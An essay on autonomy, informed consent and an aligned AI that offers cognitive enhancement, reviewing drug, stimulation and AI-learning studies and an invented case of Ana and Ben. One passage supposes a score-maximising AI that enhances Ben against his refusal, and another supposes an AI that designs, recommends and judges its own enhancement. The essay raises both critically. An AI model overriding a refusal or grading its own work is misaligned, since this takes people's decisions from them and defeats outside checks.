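# What respect for autonomy requires of an aligned AI that offers cognitive enhancement

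## Cognitive enhancement and the position of an AI that offers it

Cognitive enhancement improves a healthy person's thinking, memory, attention or self-control beyond what treating an illness would restore. A student with no attention disorder who takes a stimulant to study for longer is attempting it, and so is a volunteer who wears a headset that passes a weak current through the scalp. Philosophers and doctors have mostly debated enhancement with drugs. But an AI system may become able to devise much stronger enhancements and offer them to people it wants to help. The question is what respect for a person's autonomy would require of that system. Autonomy here means governing one's own life by one's own values and reasons.

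### The disputed border with treatment

Most definitions of enhancement depend on an idea of health. The 2015 review *Pills or Push-Ups?* adopts one from the neuroscientist Martin Dresler and colleagues, which defines enhancement as improving the mind "beyond what is necessary to sustain or restore good health". In *AI as IA*, the philosophers Erler and Müller (2025) instead count an intervention as enhancement if it raises some function above the normal range or gives someone a capability that people normally lack.

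Both definitions need a line between the healthy and the ill, and that line is not fixed. *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* (Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, 2025) drew on a large study of American children aged eight to eleven, some of whom had taken a prescription stimulant on the morning of a brain scan. Of the children who had taken one, 21 per cent had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) under strict criteria and 76 per cent under looser criteria. So for more than half of them, whether the drug counted as a treatment depended on which criteria the researchers used.

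Some interventions also count as both treatment and enhancement. Erler and Müller give the example of COVID-19 vaccines, which protect health by conferring an immunity that is not part of the normal human condition. Similarly, a paralysed person who moves a cursor by thought has regained an ordinary ability, but exercises it in a way that people normally can't.

One response is to drop the distinction between treatment and enhancement and count as enhancement anything that raises a person's chance of a good life. *Neuroenhancement* (Erler and Forlini, 2020) avoids this "welfarist" definition because it makes enhancement good by definition. That caution seems right, and the distinction between treatment and enhancement still has clear cases on either side, even if it is blurred. It also matters in practice, because illness gives a doctor a reason to act that most patients share, which is to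 get back what they had. With a healthy person that reason is missing, and whether a change counts as an improvement depends much more on what she wants to do with her mind.

### The means, and what they achieve today

Means of enhancement differ in how much they change a person's own functioning, and external tools change it least. A calculator does the multiplication for its user but leaves her mathematical ability unchanged. Erler and Müller therefore reserve "enhancement" for changes in a person's own functioning and use "intellectual augmentation" for the wider class that also includes tools. On their account, most present AI advisers, such as the systems that help clinicians make a diagnosis, are probably tools.

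Training, sleep and exercise change a person slowly and through her own activity. *Pills or Push-Ups?* compared computer training, exercise and sleep with caffeine and two prescription drugs, and found the drugs no more effective. The public nonetheless regards the drugs as different in kind.

Research on drugs has centred on methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and dextroamphetamine, which doctors prescribe for ADHD, and on modafinil, which they prescribe for the sleep disorder narcolepsy. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled 47 studies that compared a single dose with a placebo in healthy, rested adults. They expressed each effect as a standardised mean difference: the average score on the drug minus the average on placebo, divided by the spread of the scores. By convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5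 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one. These are the results of Roberts and colleagues:

| Drug | Studies | Overall effect | Abilities with a significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | updating of working memory (0.28) |
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), inhibitory control (0.27) |
| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | 0.21, not significant | none |

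If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.21 moves a person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The largest effect in the table, for recall on methylphenidate, would move her to about the 67th. Modafinil's overall effect fell within the range that Roberts and colleagues treated as negligible. They also suggest that researchers can probably rule out dextroamphetamine, but their data don't support so strong a claim, because the drug's estimated effect equals that of methylphenidate, with a much wider margin of error (from −0.06 to 0.47). The true averages may be lower than these estimates, since another 22 papers reported too little data to include and many of them had found no effect.

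Recalling things in a laboratory test is also very different from doing a day's work. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) used the knapsack problem, which they consider closer to everyday tasks in difficulty. A person must pick the most valuable set from ten or twelve items of different weights and values without going over a weight limit. Forty healthy adults took each of the three drugs and a placebo, in sessions at least a week apart, without knowing which they were taking.

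People tried harder on the drugs. With methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they spent on the hardest ones with placebo. The extra effort on modafinil was smaller and not significant. But with all three drugs, each move of an item added less value. People found the best set about half the time with or without a drug, and the average value of their answers fell slightly on the drugs. Their searches also became more random, in that the first full knapsack they put together shared fewer items with the best one. People whose moves added more value than average on placebo tended to drop below average on the drugs, while the weaker performers rose. Standard cognitive tests did not predict who would gain and who would lose. The trial tested only forty people on one kind of puzzle, so it cannot settle how these drugs affect a working life, but it shows that people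 can try harder without thinking better.

Newer evidence is not much more encouraging. Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025), in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, had 75 students study four short texts and sit an exam on them a day later. One group took methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and a third took only placebo. Their average grades were 6.6, 7.0 and 6.4 out of ten, and the differences were not significant. A Bayesian analysis also favoured no effect. Still, the paper's title overstates the result, because groups of about 25 could easily miss a gain of the size in the table above.

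Brain imaging offers one explanation for this. Among 5,795 children, Kay and colleagues found that stimulant use was associated with altered connections in brain regions tied to arousal and reward, in a pattern much like that of longer sleep. They found no significant difference in the brain's attention networks. A small trial of methylphenidate in five healthy adults reproduced the main changes. Kay and colleagues infer that stimulants make people more awake and make a task feel more worth doing. If they are right, the best-known cognitive enhancers work largely by changing motivation, and it is already hard to separate changing what a person can do from changing what she wants with existing drugs. They also cite earlier experiments in which strong performers did no better on stimulants, or did worse, but believed they had improved. A user's report that the drug works is therefore weak evidence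 that it does.

Electrical stimulation through the scalp acts on the brain without drugs or surgery. *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 randomised trials in which healthy adults trained on mental tasks with either a real or a sham current. The real current improved working memory by 0.19, measured on nearly the same scale as the drug results. The gain was 0.42 on tasks people had practised and a non-significant 0.13 on memory tasks they had not, but the difference between the two gains was not significant either. Wang and colleagues judged only one of 40 sets of results to be at low risk of bias.

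There is less evidence for enhancement with implants. Brain–computer interfaces read signals from the brain, and some also stimulate it. The most precise kind needs electrodes inside the skull, and the surgery risks bleeding, infection and brain damage. In *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, Gordon and Seth (2024) discuss implants for healthy people largely as a prospect, since the main uses are medical. The prospect has been real enough for the policy institute RAND Europe to report on augmentative interfaces. According to Erler and Forlini, early research on memory implants suggests some potential in humans. Other work is still being done in animals. In *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement*, Dastin-van Rijn, Sachse and colleagues (2025) used rats to test whether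 an algorithm can find the stimulation settings that improve an individual's control over its own responses.

The deepest enhancements would change ability or motive directly and reliably, which nobody can yet do. Philosophers already discuss crude precursors. Erler and Forlini mention the beta-blocker propranolol, which can blunt the emotional force of a traumatic memory, and proposals to use the hormone oxytocin to increase empathy or strengthen a couple's attachment. A technology that did such things precisely could improve a person's memory or change what they care about, and perhaps improve their memory by changing what they care about.

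### What an aligned AI would add

With effects this modest, a healthy adult can treat taking a smart drug as a fairly small decision, side effects aside. The decision could become much bigger if an AI understood the brain far better than any researcher does today. Such an AI could invent an enhancement, recommend it to a particular person, carry it out, and then judge whether it had worked.

*Personalized home based neurostimulation via AI optimization augments sustained attention* (Cohen Kadosh, Ciobotaru and colleagues, 2025) describes a modest forerunner, an algorithm that set the strength of a brain stimulator for healthy people at home. It used each person's head size and score on an attention test, and it learned from the result of every session. In the controlled trial, stimulation had no overall effect, and a benefit appeared only among people with low initial scores. *Feasibility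 and Effectiveness of Personalized Home‐Based Neurostimulation for Teachers Experiencing Work‐Related Rumination* (Ciobotaru, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a related system did no better than sham stimulation in a trial with 38 schoolteachers who brooded about work.

These results matter less than how little the attention algorithm controlled. Researchers decided what to improve and how to score it. Staff explained the study and asked volunteers to wait at least 24 hours before returning a signed consent form. A research ethics committee of the British Ministry of Defence approved the work. Cohen Kadosh and colleagues report that they had wanted to pay participants according to performance, but ethical concerns prevented it.

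Doctors work under similar limits. A doctor who prescribes modafinil recommends it and may follow up the result, but a company developed the drug and a regulator decided which conditions it may be marketed for. *The impact of neuroscience on society* notes that modafinil, amphetamine and methylphenidate all require a prescription, and that the last two are more strictly controlled because of their potential for abuse. The patient can ask a second doctor, and researchers with no part in the prescription can run a trial like that of Bowman and colleagues and publish the disappointing results. Each of these people can catch the others' mistakes.

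If one system does all four jobs and has a wrong idea of what better thinking is, that idea will shape the design, then the advice, and finally the test, so the enhancement will pass. This problem comes from combining the jobs, so it would arise even if the system were honest. Erler and Müller propose that AI advisers be certified, as human advisers are, and give a detailed justification for each recommendation. Both measures would involve outsiders again, provided that the outsiders can follow the justification.

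They also worry about a cruder danger, that a manufacturer could program its adviser to steer users towards the firm's own interests. We can set that danger aside by assuming that the AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably acts on the aims its designers and users intend, and that those aims include real concern for people. This is a very large assumption, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that it holds. But it lets us examine the difficulties that remain even when the AI has nothing to sell and no malice towards anyone.

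Even an AI that cares about a person has to decide how to measure her good. In the knapsack trial, methylphenidate succeeded when judged by the time people put in but failed when judged by the value they gained per move. The AI would have to choose between such measures or ask her, and her answer might change once the enhancement had changed her. It would also know far more than she does about what the procedure would do, and its good intentions would not remove that inequality of power. She would still have a right to be asked, as patients do even when their doctor is kind.

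### Ana and Ben

In an invented case, an aligned AI offers Ana, a teacher with a religious faith, an enhancement in five stages that would improve her memory and reasoning. She can undo the first three stages, but the last two are permanent. The AI predicts a 30 per cent chance that she will lose her faith. Her brother Ben receives the same offer and refuses it.

Ana is not ill, so nobody can defend the offer as restoring something she has lost. The AI does not want her to lose her faith; that would be a side effect of a change meant to help. If the prediction is sound, about thirty of a hundred people in her position would lose their faith, but the prediction does not specify how. Sharper reasoning might lead her to reject arguments she now accepts, or one of the stages might dull whatever in her responds to prayer, with no argument involved. The case also does not specify whether her beliefs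 are true.

The size of the gain also matters. If five stages did for Ana only what methylphenidate does for recall, she would be risking her faith to move from the middle of the class to the 67th percentile, and a friend could easily advise her. Her choice is hard because the improvement she is offered is far greater than any in the trials.

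## What autonomy is, and whether enhancement can increase it

A better memory and sharper reasoning might help Ana to run her own life. They might also leave her living a life determined by the AI's design. To tell these outcomes apart, we need to know what it is to govern oneself, which philosophers disagree about. They mostly agree on the clearest failures, and the favourite examples are brainwashing and addiction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002). Theories of autonomy try to explain what an addict lacks when she acts on a motive that is in some sense her own but that she does not seem to control.

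### Four accounts applied to Ana

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as the desire for a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about desires. An unwilling addict craves the drug but wants not to be moved by the craving, while a willing addict has the same craving and does not object to it. Frankfurt was writing about freedom of the will, but later writers adopted his view as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. On that model, people govern themselves when they act on desires they endorse.

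By this test, Ana could lose her faith and remain fully autonomous, provided she is content without it. She would fall short only if she still wanted to want to pray but no longer wanted to pray. The source of her contentment doesn't affect the result, which is a serious weakness here because an enhancement might cause both the loss of faith and the contentment. *Can self-validating neuroenhancement be autonomous?* examines this possibility.

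Gerald Dworkin developed a similar theory but dropped the requirement that people identify with their desires. He required instead that they be able to reflect critically on their desires and accept or try to change them. *Autonomy and Enhancement* (Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) points out that Dworkin also required some freedom from distorting influences such as deception and manipulation. On his view, Ana would still be autonomous if she asked herself whether she was glad to have lost her faith and answered no. If the procedure left her unable to ask the question, she would be less autonomous, however happy she felt.

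John Christman judges whether a desire is autonomous by its history. According to Pömsl's summary in *Autonomie und neue biomedizinische Technologien* (2021), Christman requires that the person would not have resisted the desire's development if she had paid attention to it. She must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and nothing may be inhibiting her self-reflection.

Christman's test distinguishes the two ways in which Ana might lose her faith. If she watched herself find a flaw in an argument for God's existence, she would probably accept the result, even if she regretted it. If she watched one of the stages dull her response to prayer, she might well try to stop it. Frankfurt's test can't distinguish these cases if she ends up equally content in both. But Christman's test is also problematic, because the answer may depend on whether we imagine Ana watching as she was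 before the procedure or as she is after it.

Other philosophers, including John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, hold that people govern themselves only if their motives respond to a wide enough range of reasons. Better reasoning would normally help Ana with this, because she would notice more of the reasons relevant to a choice. But a stage that dulled her response to prayer would cut her off from reasons she used to have if prayer had put her in touch with something real, and would cost her no reasons if it hadn't. So an AI that relied on this account would have to decide whether Ana's religion is true. A milder version requires only that she can follow her own reasoning and adjust her motives to it, even if she starts from false beliefs, so an AI that used it would not have to make that decision.

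All these accounts concentrate on Ana's psychology. Feminist philosophers developed "relational" accounts, which deny that autonomy requires self-sufficiency (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*). Catriona Mackenzie and others argue that the people around someone can prevent her from governing herself by denying her the self-respect and self-trust she needs to form her own views. Marina Oshana goes further and holds that a person is autonomous only if her social position leaves her in real control of her life, whatever her state of mind. Even feminists disagree about this. Khader (2020) notes that some of them see a victim of racism who joins an anti-racist movement as a model of autonomy, while Oshana thinks racism has reduced that person's autonomy.

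If Oshana is right, we need to know more about Ana's circumstances. Her school might be about to dismiss its slower teachers. Or only the AI might be able to maintain her new abilities. She could then reason better than before but be less autonomous. An aligned AI might never use that power against her, but she would still depend on its goodwill.

### The argument that better reasoning increases autonomy

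Schaefer and colleagues wanted a case for enhancement that people could accept whichever theory of autonomy they held. They therefore looked for an "overlapping consensus", meaning a feature that all the main theories treat as contributing to autonomy. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. On all the leading accounts, reasoning contributes to autonomy, though on none of them is it the whole of autonomy.
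2. If a feature contributes to autonomy on all the leading accounts, improving it will generally make people more autonomous.
3. Cognitive enhancement can improve reasoning.
4. So cognitive enhancement will generally make people more autonomous.
5. Autonomy is valuable.
6. So the value of autonomy gives us a reason to pursue cognitive enhancement.

By reasoning they mean logical competence, comprehension and critical analysis. They defend the first premise partly by examining theories of autonomy. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, for example, has to recognise the conflict between her desires before she can begin to resolve it. They also argue that the standard violations of autonomy, which are brainwashing, manipulation, deception and lack of self-awareness, all undermine it by interfering with reasoning. For example, someone who moves to England believing it is sunny has not really chosen England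 because it is best for her.

Schaefer and colleagues turn to Solomon Asch's experiments of the early 1950s for evidence that good reasoners are harder to influence. Asch showed that people will give obviously wrong answers about the length of a line when everyone else in the room does so. Follow-up studies found that more intelligent people conformed less. But these studies compared different people, so they don't show that raising one person's intelligence would make her more independent. Schaefer and colleagues knew of no similar studies of deception.

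They claim only that enhancement will generally increase autonomy. They accept that someone might deliberate so much that she never decides, and that someone whose basic beliefs are false might use a better mind to build a more elaborate system of false beliefs. They reply that the second worry would count equally against education, and this reply seems fair.

The third premise is weaker, at least for existing methods. Schaefer and colleagues concede that some cognitive skills, such as doing complex mathematics or recalling obscure words, have little to do with autonomy on many accounts. They count memory as relevant where it helps a person understand herself and the world. But the gains in recall on methylphenidate were measured in laboratory tests, and the drugs in the knapsack trial did not improve people's choices.

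Pömsl and Friedrich dispute the second premise. They accuse Schaefer and colleagues of "philosophical isolationism", which means taking one element from each theory and ignoring the rest. The unwilling addict already knows that she has a problem. She lacks control over her craving, and more intelligence may not give her that control. Many people can explain their difficulties in life clearly and still not overcome them. Many intelligent Germans conformed to the Nazi regime.

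Pömsl and Friedrich also draw on the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who argued that once people are competent to make their own decisions, further intelligence does not make them better qualified to live by their own values. More reasoning might then increase autonomy only for people below the threshold of competence. But many of those people have dementia or a severe intellectual disability, or are in a coma, and Pömsl and Friedrich doubt that the usual enhancers would help them much.

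Feinberg's threshold fits the right to decide, since a professor of logic has no more right than Ben to turn down an operation. It fits less well as a measure of how well people govern their lives, because competent adults still differ in how easily they see through a misleading contract or notice that they are repeating an old mistake. Schaefer and colleagues argue that if nothing above the threshold mattered, very few acts of deception would reduce anyone's autonomy, which is hard to believe. The second premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Better reasoning can make a competent person more autonomous, but how much it helps depends on what else she lacks, and it may not help the addict at all.

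In a further reply, *Autonomy and the limits of cognitive enhancement* (2020), Lewis narrows the conclusion, arguing that direct cognitive interventions can enhance only some dimensions of autonomy. He distinguishes the capacity for autonomy from its exercise and its achievement, and conditions of competence from conditions of authenticity, which concern whether a person's values are her own.

The five stages might give Ana the capacity to examine her life more carefully, but exercising that capacity takes time and some willingness to be disturbed. Even if she does examine her life and decides to leave teaching, she might not achieve the life she chose because she can't afford to leave. Schaefer and colleagues allow in a footnote that some readers may prefer to speak of enhancing the "opportunity for autonomy", but they consider the difference unimportant for their purposes. The difference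 matters for an AI trying to find out whether it has helped. The AI could test Ana's reasoning in an afternoon, but it would have to learn how she lives, perhaps for years, to find out whether she had become more autonomous.

### Respecting Ben's decision and promoting his capacity

Suppose, though, that enhancement would increase Ben's capacity for autonomy. Respecting his autonomy means leaving the decision about enhancement to him, while promoting it means increasing his ability to make decisions. The two usually go together, as when a doctor explains a treatment clearly and then accepts the patient's answer. But because Ben has refused enhancement, giving it to him would promote his autonomy without respecting it.

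Suppose a system scores each person's capacity for autonomy from 0 to 100 each year and tries to maximize the lifetime total. Ben scores 60 and has forty years to live, so his total for those years would be 2,400 without enhancement. Enhancement would raise his score to 80 and his total to 3,200. The shock of having it imposed might lower his score by 20 points for two years, a loss of 40 points against a gain of 800. The system would therefore enhance Ben against his will to increase his autonomy.

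If the AI is to respect Ben's decision, his refusal has to limit what the AI may do to him, even when overriding it would produce a higher score. If the designers made the system subtract a fixed number of points whenever it overrode someone, a large enough improvement in reasoning would still outweigh the penalty. Scoring the system on something broader than reasoning, such as people's options, would not solve the problem, because Ben's refusal would still only raise or lower a total.

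Schaefer and colleagues consider an objection of this kind, which they associate with Immanuel Kant. The objection is that we can't justify violating a person's autonomy in order to promote it, just as we can't justify lying to someone by saying it will make her better at spotting lies. They reply that an embryo being genetically enhanced is not yet an autonomous agent, so it has no present decision to violate, and its parents have to choose without its input either way. They add that giving strict priority to a right against enhancement would undermine the idea that directing one's own life is so important.

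The answer about embryos may be right, but it does not apply to Ben, who is an adult and has answered the question. The additional point doesn't apply to him either. If we care about Ben's ability to direct his life because it is *his* life, it would be strange to improve that ability by taking one of the biggest decisions of his life away from him. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* likewise argues that a person whose moral character is changed against his will loses his say in who he becomes.

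Schaefer and colleagues reject the idea that Ben's refusal counts for less if he refused because he reasons badly. They write that differing levels of autonomy do not justify differing levels of paternalism, and that the proper response to someone's limited autonomy is generally to help him make his own decision. For Ben, that might mean giving him a clearer explanation or more time, and then accepting what he says. Their practical proposals are also mild, and include funding research, subsidising enhancement as governments subsidise schools, and encouraging people to undergo it voluntarily. Their argument gives the AI a reason to offer Ben enhancement, and perhaps to make the offer a good one, but does not justify imposing it on him.

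### Abilities a person owns and abilities on loan

An AI can help people do more without making them any more capable on their own. A traveller with a translation app can hold a conversation in Japanese, but only while the app is working. Whether that matters depends on what we think is wrong with relying on others, and complete self-reliance is a poor ideal. *Intellectual autonomy, epistemic dependence and cognitive enhancement* (Carter, 2017) describes someone who never trusts testimony, never accepts guidance and actively resists being shaped by other people's opinions. She would be independent but would know very little. Carter argues that an intellectually autonomous person *should* hand over some of her thinking, but not so much that she loses the capacity to direct it.

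Carter illustrates what passing that point would look like with a thought experiment from the philosopher Michael Lynch. People in an imagined society have devices in their brains that let them look up anything by thought alone. After several generations, a disaster destroys the network, and they find the loss as unsettling as going blind. Their other ways of finding things out have withered from disuse. Carter sees a milder version in drivers who rely on satellite navigation. In simulators, these drivers were more likely than those accustomed to paper maps to pass the same place twice without noticing.

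One might conclude that an ability is a person's own only if it sits inside her head. Carter disagrees, and Lynch's case supports him, since those devices were inside people's heads. A better-known example is Mr Truetemp, invented by the philosopher Keith Lehrer, who has a thermometer implanted in his brain without his knowledge. He keeps forming correct beliefs about the temperature and has no idea why. Carter draws on the work of Duncan Pritchard and others to list what would make such a device part of a person's own mind:

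- She has it available much as she has her own memory available.
- She normally trusts what it delivers without checking each item.
- She understands that it is reliable, and has respectable grounds for thinking so.

Truetemp fails the last condition because he doesn't know about the thermometer. The people in Lynch's society know about their devices but can judge the devices' reliability only by consulting them. Carter thinks they could own the ability if they maintained other ways of forming beliefs and occasionally used these to check the device. The same goes for drugs. Someone who takes modafinil for the first time can't tell what it contributes to her thinking, but if she pays attention, she can build a track record of its effects.

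This condition would be hard for Ana to meet. If her memory became far better than anyone else's, the AI might be the only one able to tell her whether it was accurate, and she would be in the position of Lynch's people. She could still check her memories against a diary, or ask Ben, who was there for much of what she remembers.

Carter's conditions don't address who can take the ability away, which matters just as much. Ana might understand a memory device thoroughly and check it every week, but she would still lose the ability if the AI stopped supporting the device. The permanent stages of her enhancement would be more securely hers, provided they needed no outside support, because nobody could withdraw them. But Ana could not undo them either if she changed her mind.

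### Learning and working with an AI assistant

Researchers have begun to measure how help from an AI affects people's own skills. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each session, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised on problems, and then they sat an exam without any help. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others had a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had a tutoring version that used teachers' notes on each problem and gave hints instead of the answer.

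During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and those with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher. But in the exam, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had AI. Many had simply asked it for the answers. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as those without AI, so its hints prevented the harm, but despite their higher practice scores they did no measurably better alone. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot did not realise they had learned less, much as people on stimulants tend to overrate their own performance.

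Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found something similar among adults. They asked 52 software developers, most of them early in their careers, to complete short tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Half could use an AI assistant. All of them then took a quiz on the library without AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks slightly sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

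Quiz scores seem to have depended a great deal on how developers used the assistant. Those who had it write the code, or who repeatedly asked it to fix their errors, averaged below 40 per cent. Those who asked it about concepts, or had it explain the code it wrote, averaged 65 per cent or more, close to the group without AI. Only a handful of developers followed each pattern, and because they chose how to use the assistant, the more curious ones may simply have asked better questions.

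Both studies tested people soon after they had met new material. They show that people can fail to gain a skill while an AI does the work for them, which is different from losing a skill they already have. The evidence for losing existing skills is thinner, and much of the alarm about it rests on argument. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines a very capable AI that acts in humanity's best interests. Because it decides better than people do, it comes to seem illogical for them to decide for themselves. They hand over one choice after another, their ability to choose declines, and they end up under something like a conservatorship, in which a guardian legally decides for a person who cannot. Krook assumes that people will keep handing decisions over as AI improves, and that no benefit can make up for lost autonomy, but both assumptions are open to doubt. People with good accountants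 already delegate their tax returns and keep the decisions they care about, and people could do the same with AI.

Krook's scenario does not require a malicious AI, however, and the Turkish experiment shows on a small scale how it could start. The ordinary chatbot gave students what they asked for, and they ended up worse at mathematics without noticing. To promote Ana's autonomy, an AI could explain things to her instead of only giving answers, and could test her from time to time without its help. It would still have to ask her first, since she may prefer to be good at teaching and let the AI remember the dates.

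## Informed consent to a change in one's own mind

Respecting Ana's decision means asking her for it first, and bioethicists have been working out what asking properly involves since the 1970s. Informed consent is permission given voluntarily by someone who is able to decide and understands the proposal. Doctors have often settled for less. Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, cite a 1982 survey in which only 26 per cent of American doctors mentioned the patient agreeing or giving permission when asked what the term meant to them. Most seemed to think they had obtained consent once they had explained the illness and the treatment. An AI that explains things well could easily mistake its explanation for consent too.

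### The elements, applied to Ana

Beauchamp and Faden hold that informed consent, in the sense that matters morally, is an "autonomous authorization", in which a person who substantially understands the proposal, and whom nobody else controls, intentionally authorises a professional to go ahead. They separate this from consent that satisfies an institution's rules. A thoughtful fifteen-year-old can autonomously authorise an operation without giving legally valid consent, and an adult who signs a form unread may give legally valid consent without autonomously authorising anything. So Ana's signature alone would prove very little about whether she had given an autonomous authorization. The AI also has to consider her capacity, what it has disclosed, what she understood, whether she chose freely and whether she actually authorised anything.

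Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, appreciate and reason about a choice and to express a decision. Ana has it by any ordinary test. But capacity is specific to a decision and a time, and by the fourth stage three earlier changes will have altered the mind she decides with. The AI would have to assess her capacity again before each stage.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes three legal standards for disclosure. The professional standard requires doctors to mention whatever their colleagues usually mention. It doesn't help here because no profession has customs for offering cognitive enhancement. The reasonable person standard requires whatever a reasonable patient would want to know. That includes the fact that two stages are permanent, but a reasonable atheist might not care about the risk to faith. The individual standard requires whatever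 this patient would find relevant given her own values, and it fits Ana best. Under it, the AI must tell her how she might lose her faith, whether through argument or through a dulled response to prayer, and how likely that is. If the AI doesn't know how it might happen, it must tell her so.

Ana also has to apply the information to herself. She might repeat the 30 per cent figure accurately and still feel sure that a faith like hers is safe.

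Her choice must also be free of influences that, in Beauchamp and Faden's words, "engineer the outcome". A threat of dismissal from her school would be one such influence. An AI that knew which wording would win her agreement could be another, and it would be harder to detect.

Authorisation is the easiest element to overlook. If Ana replies "whatever you think best", or taps "agree" as she does on every other screen, she has gone along with a plan without authorising it. To authorise it, she has to understand that nothing will happen unless she decides it should.

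### Permission and evidence

Ana's consent would give permission, by waiving her right that others leave her brain alone. It would also be evidence that the change suits her, since she knows her own life better than most advisers do. An ordinary doctor seldom needs to distinguish the permission from the evidence, but an AI would need to if it predicted people's reactions better than they do.

Suppose that half of all people would be glad of an enhancement afterwards. The AI predicts correctly who will be glad 95 times in 100, while people judging for themselves are right 70 times in 100. The AI predicts that Ben would be glad, and Ben refuses. If the two judgments err independently, the chance that he would be glad is still

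(0.95 × 0.30) ÷ (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70) ≈ 0.89.

Ben's refusal is weak evidence if consent matters only as evidence of what is good for him, and the AI has better evidence. But if consent is permission, he still has the right to refuse, whatever the AI calculates.

Our reason for respecting people's choices can't be only that those choices are evidence of their interests. *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk* (Pugh, 2024) borrows the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's example of a man who smokes although he knows it is bad for him. If we think others should respect his choice, it can't be because the choice is a guide to his interests. Doctors likewise accept a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion without thinking that the refusal is good for her. Dworkin held that autonomy matters because it lets people live by their own values.

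Doctors who operate on an unconscious stranger presume that he would agree, because they can't ask him. An AI can't give that reason for relying on Ben's hypothetical consent, meaning the consent he would give if he were already enhanced, because Ben is awake and has answered.

One difficulty for the permission view is explaining why consent to an enhancement must be informed, when a householder can let a guest in without hearing a list of risks. The best answer is that people consent to an act under some description of it. A man who lets a doctor touch him as part of a cancer examination has not agreed to touching for any other purpose. If the AI described the fourth stage to Ana as a memory improvement, knowing that it would also dull her response to prayer, her consent would not cover the dulling.

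Refusal doesn't have to meet the same standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who refuses safe and urgent surgery because he has misunderstood the facts, with no time left to correct him. Under usual medical practice, doctors still may not strap him down and operate. Some philosophers would allow force in similar cases. But if the usual practice is right, Ben doesn't need to understand the enhancement well for his refusal to stand.

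Ana's consent would make it permissible to go ahead, but she could still be wrong about what suits her. An AI that cared about her would therefore have to keep checking whether the change suited her.

### How well people understand what they agree to

Researchers have tested understanding mostly in clinical trials, where the rules on consent are strict. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, pooled 103 studies covering 135 groups of participants or their guardians. These are some of their estimates:

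| Part of the consent | Share who understood it |
|---|---|
| Freedom to withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| Potential benefits | 74.0% |
| Potential risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Able to name at least one risk | 54.9% |
| What a placebo is | 53.3% |
| That chance decides who gets which treatment | 52.1% |

Tam and colleagues found no improvement in participants' understanding over thirty years. Some studies questioned people months or years after they consented, so the figures partly measure forgetting. Unlike Ana, many participants were also seriously ill.

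Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed 14 studies and concluded that only a small minority of patients understood matters such as risks and randomisation. Their data are more mixed, with understanding of randomisation ranging from 10 per cent in one study to 96 per cent in another. An Argentine study in their review is more worrying for Ana, because 51 per cent of participants rated their own knowledge of the trial as high but only 14 per cent scored high on a test.

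A newer experiment found the same overconfidence in healthy people. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) gave 334 American adults one of three consent forms for the same stroke-prevention trial and asked them to imagine joining it. Readers of the original 21-page form answered 66 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 79 per cent for readers of a plainly worded 14-page version and 69 per cent for readers of a three-page summary. About 95 per cent of all readers felt well informed, whichever form they had read. Plain wording helps, but the AI can't find out whether Ana has understood by asking her whether she feels informed.

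AI systems might inform people better than paper consent forms do. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026), a review of 33 studies, reports that patients with AI assistance understood the risks of a procedure better than patients whose doctor led the process. Few of the studies were randomised trials, and most tested models that are now old. Simplifying a text can also remove content. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* reports that reviewers rated the descriptions of risk lower after a language model shortened the sentences in Korean consent documents for liver surgery. *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information* reports that chatbots explaining cancer operations almost never checked whether the user understood. Good doctors ask patients to explain the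 plan back in their own words. An AI could ask Ana to do that, and keep asking until her account was right.

*Toward Informed User Decisions About Pharmacological Cognitive Enhancement* (Polaris, 2022) argues that deciding whether enhancement drugs are in one's own interest takes a nuanced weighing of risks and benefits that many users cannot do, and most of these users take the drugs without medical supervision. It is responding to a liberal approach that trusts adults to make this decision for themselves. Equal access to the drugs would not make users better informed. Two students might take the same dose of methylphenidate, one with a doctor who checks her heart and tells her how small the average gain is, and the other on a friend's recommendation.

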